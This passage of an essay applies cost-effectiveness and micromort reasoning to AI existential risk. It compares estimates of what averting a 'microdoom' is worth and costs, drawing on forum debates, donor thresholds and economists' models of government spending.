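Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Hazem's 5% comes from a forum commenter who suggested 5–10% per doubling, and Hazem concedes that the true figure is near zero if today's research proves useless against future systems. The 30% for replaceability is also a judgement. Hazem supports it with figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. These figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if applicants are multiplying faster than jobs, a job that one person declines is more likely to go to someone else good.

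In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the general case against taking such calculations literally. He argued that an estimate built from guesses has to be combined with a prior, which is what a person expected before seeing the calculation, and that most people adjust far too little. GiveWell had found that studying a charity's cost-effectiveness more closely tended to reveal more "unwarranted optimism".

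The adjustment can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone's prior is that a safety career averts 0.1 microdooms, give or take a factor of 10, and a model with the same margin of error gives 49. Weighting the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives about 2. If the model could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the prior gets four times the model's weight and the answer falls to about 0.3.

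This objection is probably stronger for AI safety than for the health charities Karnofsky was writing about. A charity that distributes malaria nets can eventually find out whether fewer children died and correct its estimate, but a safety researcher may never get comparable feedback.

Hazem responds by looking for a lower bound. If a career still beats the alternative when every input is pessimistic, the exact values matter less. The correction helped this argument because the mistaken risk figure was far too low for the group it was supposed to represent. But the bound may not hold if even one input is too optimistic, and the effect per doubling could be well below 5%.

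*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* concludes from the same uncertainty that people early in their careers should consider diversifying, either by doing work that supports other people's impact or by earning money to donate. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this for someone who wants to maximise expected impact, because a very uncertain option can still have the highest expected impact. The case is stronger if the uncertainty also lowers the expected impact, as Karnofsky thought it should.

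### Work that raises the risk

All of these calculations assume that safety work helps. In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens called the possibility that it does harm the biggest thing missing from the model. He believed that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He also worried, with less confidence, that research on making current models behave crowds out work that would matter more for far more capable systems.

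Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in the same discussion and wrote that it is very hard even to have a neutral effect. He argued that nonsense research does harm by taking up attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their results feed false hope. He thought a person's effect is bound to be large, and that the hard part is "having the sign end up positive".

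Hazem suggested a 90% chance that safety work cuts the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The net effect is then an 8% cut per doubling, which lowers the estimate by only a fifth. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of doing nothing and, if it does have an effect, a 70% chance of a good one. If the good and bad effects were equally large, the net benefit would be 40% of what an estimate that treated every effect as good would give.

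On either set of numbers, safety work remains worthwhile on average. That would change only if harm were about as likely as benefit, or much larger when it occurred. Yudkowsky seems to think harm is at least that likely for most work, and the people who built these models do not. They disagree about how past research affected the pace of AI development, and none of the models contains evidence about that. Dickens thought that improving the model's inputs mattered less than having a theory of how past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. This seems right for an individual, who can choose which kind of safety work to do.

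### The missing time horizon

According to the 2023 post, the microdoom is useful because people who disagree enormously about how many people will live in the future can still compare projects by how many microdooms each averts.

A commenter replied that people estimating microdooms also need to agree on how long the danger lasts. A microdoom is a share of total existential risk, while a project usually lowers the risk over a particular period. Two people can therefore agree on the project's effect and still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts.

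Suppose the risk is 10% in the coming decade, and a project lowers it to 9.9%. If the danger then ends, the project has averted 1,000 microdooms. If the risk is 10% in each of the following nine decades, the project raises humanity's chance of surviving the century from 34.87% to 34.91%, which is about 390 microdooms. If the risk stays at 10% per decade for a thousand years, the project averts only 0.03 microdooms, because a later catastrophe would almost certainly undo the gain.

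A count of microdooms becomes definite once it has a date, as in "microdooms by 2100", just as a count of micromorts becomes definite once it refers to one operation or one year. But the date cannot be arbitrary if the purpose is to protect the long-term future, because averting a catastrophe before 2100 is worth less if another one is likely soon afterwards.

### Log-odds as an alternative

In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by humanity's log-odds of survival. He thought survival very unlikely and suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", with each doubling of the odds counting as one more bit of dignity. The framing was partly a joke, but the unit is well defined. If the probability of survival rises from p to q, the gain in bits is

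log₂[q / (1 − q)] − log₂[p / (1 − p)].

Raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% averts 10,000 microdooms, and so does raising it from 50% to 51%. In log-odds, which is Yudkowsky's measure, the first gains about 1.01 bits and the second about 0.06. The same absolute improvement therefore counts for far more on his measure when the probability of survival is near 1% than when it is near 50%.

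Maximising the log-odds of survival as a final goal leads to strange choices. A gamble with equal chances of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival has an overall survival probability of 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But its average log-odds correspond to a survival probability of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5%, even though it is more likely to end in extinction. They might also avoid learning which situation they were in, since finding out can lower their average log-odds.

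The measure makes more sense for judging one step in a long effort. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 1% and ten projects each double the odds, raising it to about 91%. The first project averts only 9,800 microdooms and the seventh averts 171,000, even though both double the odds and could have come in either order. Counting only immediate microdooms would therefore undervalue the first project if the other nine were likely to follow, but not if they were unlikely to.

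## What is averting a microdoom worth, and what does it cost?

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so for a donor who cares only about people alive today, averting a microdoom is a better use of money than those charities if it costs less than $40 million. Donors' estimates of the actual cost mostly range from $20,000 to $12 million.

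The price of a microdoom can mean several things, and Nuño Sempere (2026) separates them in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a piece he had written some years earlier for the charity analysts SoGive:

- What a saved world is worth. This is the number of lives saved multiplied by what people think a life is worth, which may be $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of it.
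- What would beat global health charity. This multiplies the same lives by $5,000, the cheapest price at which a donor can save one elsewhere.
- What a donor with a limited budget should pay. This depends on the cheapest reduction in risk that anyone is offering.

Sempere thought that people had overvalued projects meant to protect the long-term future because they confused these questions. He compared these projects to his headphones, which he valued at $6,000 or more because they helped him work. He would have been foolish to pay that much, since excellent headphones cost less than $500.

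### From $40 million to $32 billion

Averting a microdoom is worth far more if future people count. In 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum calculated this value using assumptions from the philosopher David Thorstad. The assumptions are that the risk of catastrophe is 20% this century, 20% in the next and 0.1% per century after that, while the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 100 years. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms, would then be worth 128 billion lives. Each microdoom averted would be worth 6.4 million lives, or $32 billion at $5,000 per life.

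A short formula reproduces the result. If r is the risk next century and s is the risk in each century after that, surviving the present century gains

1 + (1 − r) / s

centuries of human life on average. With r at 20% and s at 0.1%, this comes to 801. The present generation accounts for one of those centuries and future people for the other 800, which explains why $32 billion is 800 times $40 million.

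The value of averting a microdoom depends almost entirely on s. If the later risk is 1% per century, averting a microdoom is worth $3.2 billion. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, humanity can expect only five more centuries, and the value drops to $200 million.

The person who started the forum discussion asked how anybody could know that later risk would be so low, or that a reduction achieved today would last. They wanted organisations that fund this work to publish their calculations and defend these assumptions.

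This objection seems to show that $32 billion can't be treated as a known value. It weakens the $40 million figure much less, since that figure is based on the lives of people already alive. But the same person also doubted that anyone could know how much a safety measure reduces the risk, and that doubt applies to every cost estimate below.

### What donors say they would pay

In 2021 a forum user called Linch asked how much people would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Linch's answer was $100 million to $1 billion, or $1–10 million per microdoom. According to Sempere, this estimate was based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Linch was comfortable funding work at the low end of the range and leaned against funding it at the high end, though research or seed funding might still be worthwhile there. A year later Linch called the numbers off the cuff and worried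 that people would base large decisions on them.

Other answers were much higher. A user called Khorton estimated $35 million per microdoom based on the value of saving people now alive, close to the $40 million above. Sempere's answer at the time was at least $700 million. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which is $200 million per microdoom. Sempere notes that this figure seems to have been a threshold for deciding whether a project beats global development work. A donor could accept it for that purpose and still refuse to pay $200 million to avert a microdoom when another project would avert one for $2 million.

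His own thresholds are for choosing among projects that reduce existential risk. For the most demanding one, he divided the money available for this work ($3–15 billion) by the total risk over roughly the next century (7–30%). The mean result was $54,000 per microdoom. If donors could keep reducing risk at about that price, their money would eliminate all of it, so he thought they should be eager to fund anything that cheap. The threshold rises as donors' wealth grows, and his estimate of that wealth is several years old.

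For the weakest threshold, he imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $30 million per microdoom. He would reject anything more expensive, because humanity could not solve the problem at that price even with an enormous effort. He conceded that a limit on what civilisation can spend doesn't strictly apply to a small donor. Still, $30 million is a convenient limit, since it is just under the $40 million at which saving present lives through health charities becomes a better use of money.

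### What a microdoom costs

Sempere estimated the cost per microdoom averted by dividing the AI safety field's total spending by its total reduction in existential risk. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had reduced the risk by 0.01% to 2%. The result was $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom, with a median of $267,000. The mean was $938 million, probably because the simulation included cases in which the field had achieved almost nothing. SoGive suspected that the field had reduced the risk by more than he assumed, but also that each person cost more.

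This is an average over past work, so an additional researcher may well avert less risk for the same money. As a rough check, the 3.6-year career in Hazem's estimate would cost $250,000 to $540,000 at Sempere's salaries. If the risk from AI is 25%, that career averts about one microdoom, so the cost per microdoom is near Sempere's median. With Hazem's original risk of 0.75%, it is roughly $6–14 million.

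Several other estimates fall between $1 million and $4 million:

- The default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities have $8–20 billion buying a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. If that means percentage points, the price is $1.3–3.3 million per microdoom. Sempere's post gives $1.6–4 million per basis point, which is about a hundred times too cheap. Those amounts would be correct per microdoom for a reduction of 0.5 points, so he probably mixed up the units.
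- *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* uses 3.95 basis points per billion dollars for the effective altruism community's spending on catastrophic risks and the long-term future. That is $2.5 million per microdoom.
- *Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. For catastrophes, the site uses a "cost per microprobability", which for existential risk is the cost of a microdoom. A forum commenter gave its figure for AI safety as $1.2 million. This fits the $137 per life that a commenter on the launch post quoted, since dividing one by the other gives about 8,800 lives.

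The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI models did most of the research for Impact List and drew heavily on earlier estimates from the same community.

If averting a microdoom does cost $1.2 million, though, AI safety saves a present life for about $150, roughly 1/33 of what a health charity needs. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* likewise estimated that AI safety would beat GiveWell's charities on present lives alone, but only for about the first $3 billion, after which the cheap opportunities would be gone.

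### The value to governments

Governments usually value a life by what people would pay for their own safety, which is much more than the best charities need to save one. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life. This is $10 per micromort, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. At that rate, averting a microdoom is worth $3.3 billion to 330 million Americans. This is 82 times the donor's $40 million, even though it leaves out foreigners and future generations, because the value placed on each life is 2,000 times as high.

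*Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes that economists stop using the phrase "value of a statistical life" and instead speak of people's willingness to swap other goods and services for a "microrisk reduction" in the chance of sudden death. This term serves much the same purpose as Howard's micromort.

How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's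 practical advice is to spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

The model's spending results look too high given its own inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the main case, spending that much would cut each person's risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 per micromort. The country would pay about $11 billion to avert each microdoom, but averting one is worth only $3.3 billion. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, would buy a reduction worth only about 40 cents. The cause seems to be that the model compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

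Jones may still be right that governments should spend far more. His main case is extremely pessimistic about what the first few billion dollars would achieve, while donors think that money can avert microdooms for $1–10 million each. Even if the true cost were 300 times their estimates, the spending would still be worthwhile.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even at the very low probabilities suggested by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of the danger. They assume the payment makes AI completely safe, so the 10% measures the value of eliminating the risk and doesn't estimate how much research could reduce it.

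Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue from the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already follow. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

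The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, since it costs $400 million per millionth of probability averted and each millionth is worth $646 million. Shulman and Thornley's better guess is that the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which lowers the cost to $80 million per millionth. These millionths are not quite microdooms, because humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people. We can also infer little from these figures about the price of AI safety, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. To justify that $10 billion alone, the AI measures would have to avert only about 16 millionths, or 0.0016 percentage points, of risk. Shulman and Thornley offer no separate estimate for AI.

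| Estimate | Year | Method | Dollars per microdoom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Worth** | | | |
| Present lives | – | 8,000 lives at $5,000 | $40 million |
| Forum reply | 2023 | Thorstad's assumptions, $5,000 per life | $32 billion |
| Jones | 2025 | 330 million Americans at $10 per micromort | $3.3 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | about 2025 | American lives at $7 million, discounted | $646 million* |
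| **Funding bars** | | | |
| Linch | 2021 | Gut feeling about available grants | $1–10 million |
| Khorton | 2021 | Value of saving present lives | $35 million |
| Sempere's first answer | 2021 | Comparison with global health | at least $700 million |
| Open Philanthropy | by 2021 | Comparison with global development | $200 million |
| Sempere, fund eagerly | published 2026 | Donors' money divided by total risk | $54,000 |
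| Sempere, reject above | published 2026 | Largest conceivable project | about $30 million |
| **Cost** | | | |
| Sempere, AI safety research | published 2026 | Field's spending divided by its effect | $18,000–12.5 million |
| Rethink Priorities | undated | Default model settings | $1.3–3.3 million |
| *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* | undated | Effective altruism spending on catastrophic risks | $2.5 million |
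| Impact List | 2026 | AI-assisted synthesis, quoted by a commenter | $1.2 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | about 2025 | Package against three kinds of catastrophe | $80–400 million* |

*Per millionth of the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

### Applying Howard's limits to AI

What follows applies Howard's model to AI and is not his own view.

Jones's 1% risk is 10,000 micromorts, ten times Howard's limit for using a single price. Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks, often around 100 micromorts. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case is within the limit, since it reduces each American's risk by about 550 micromorts.

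Going somewhat beyond the limit does little harm when people are paying for safety, as with Howard's white pill. At $2.43 per micromort, his base-case man would pay about $24,300, or 1.2 years' consumption, to remove a 1% risk. Jones's $100,000 is about 1.8 years' consumption for an average American, which is fairly close. But many people put the risk from AI well above 1%. At 15%, the same multiplication gives $364,500, slightly more than everything the base-case man owns.

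This problem affects the price of removing the whole risk, but not the price of averting a single microdoom, which removes only one micromort per person however much risk remains. The remaining risk makes that reduction more valuable, because money is no use to someone who dies. Under Howard's equations, a man who already faces a 20% chance of death would pay about $3.04 to avert a micromort.

Building dangerous AI is more like offering people the black pill, since they take on a risk in return for greater wealth. Howard's base-case man refuses any sum to accept a risk above 10.3%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the mean estimate of existential risk was over 10%. Someone with the same preferences as the base-case man who believed that estimate, and expected the catastrophe to kill him soon, would be close to rejecting AI no matter how much wealth it brought.

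Economists have reached very different limits on how much extinction risk from AI is worth accepting. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a one-off extinction risk at the moment of AI takeover only if it is below 0.28%. Jones found in earlier work that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Longer life would not change the 10.3% limit in Howard's model, where even an endless, infinitely rich life has a finite value. The limits differ because each model has its own way of valuing extremely good outcomes, which nobody has experienced.

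In practice, AI developers don't give most people a choice about the risk. Howard's threshold for a serious imposed risk is $10, or roughly four micromorts at the base-case price. His alternative threshold is a thousandth of average income, or about nine micromorts at $10 each, using GDP per head as a proxy for income. The superforecasters' estimated 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is 3,800 micromorts for someone who would otherwise live until then, more than 400 times either threshold.

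Under Howard's rules, the developer would need the consent of every such person. Multiplying one price by 330 million people, as the government calculations do, would not count as consent. His market in options wouldn't help much either, because it relied on finding a willing town, and an AI system that could kill everyone endangers people in every town.
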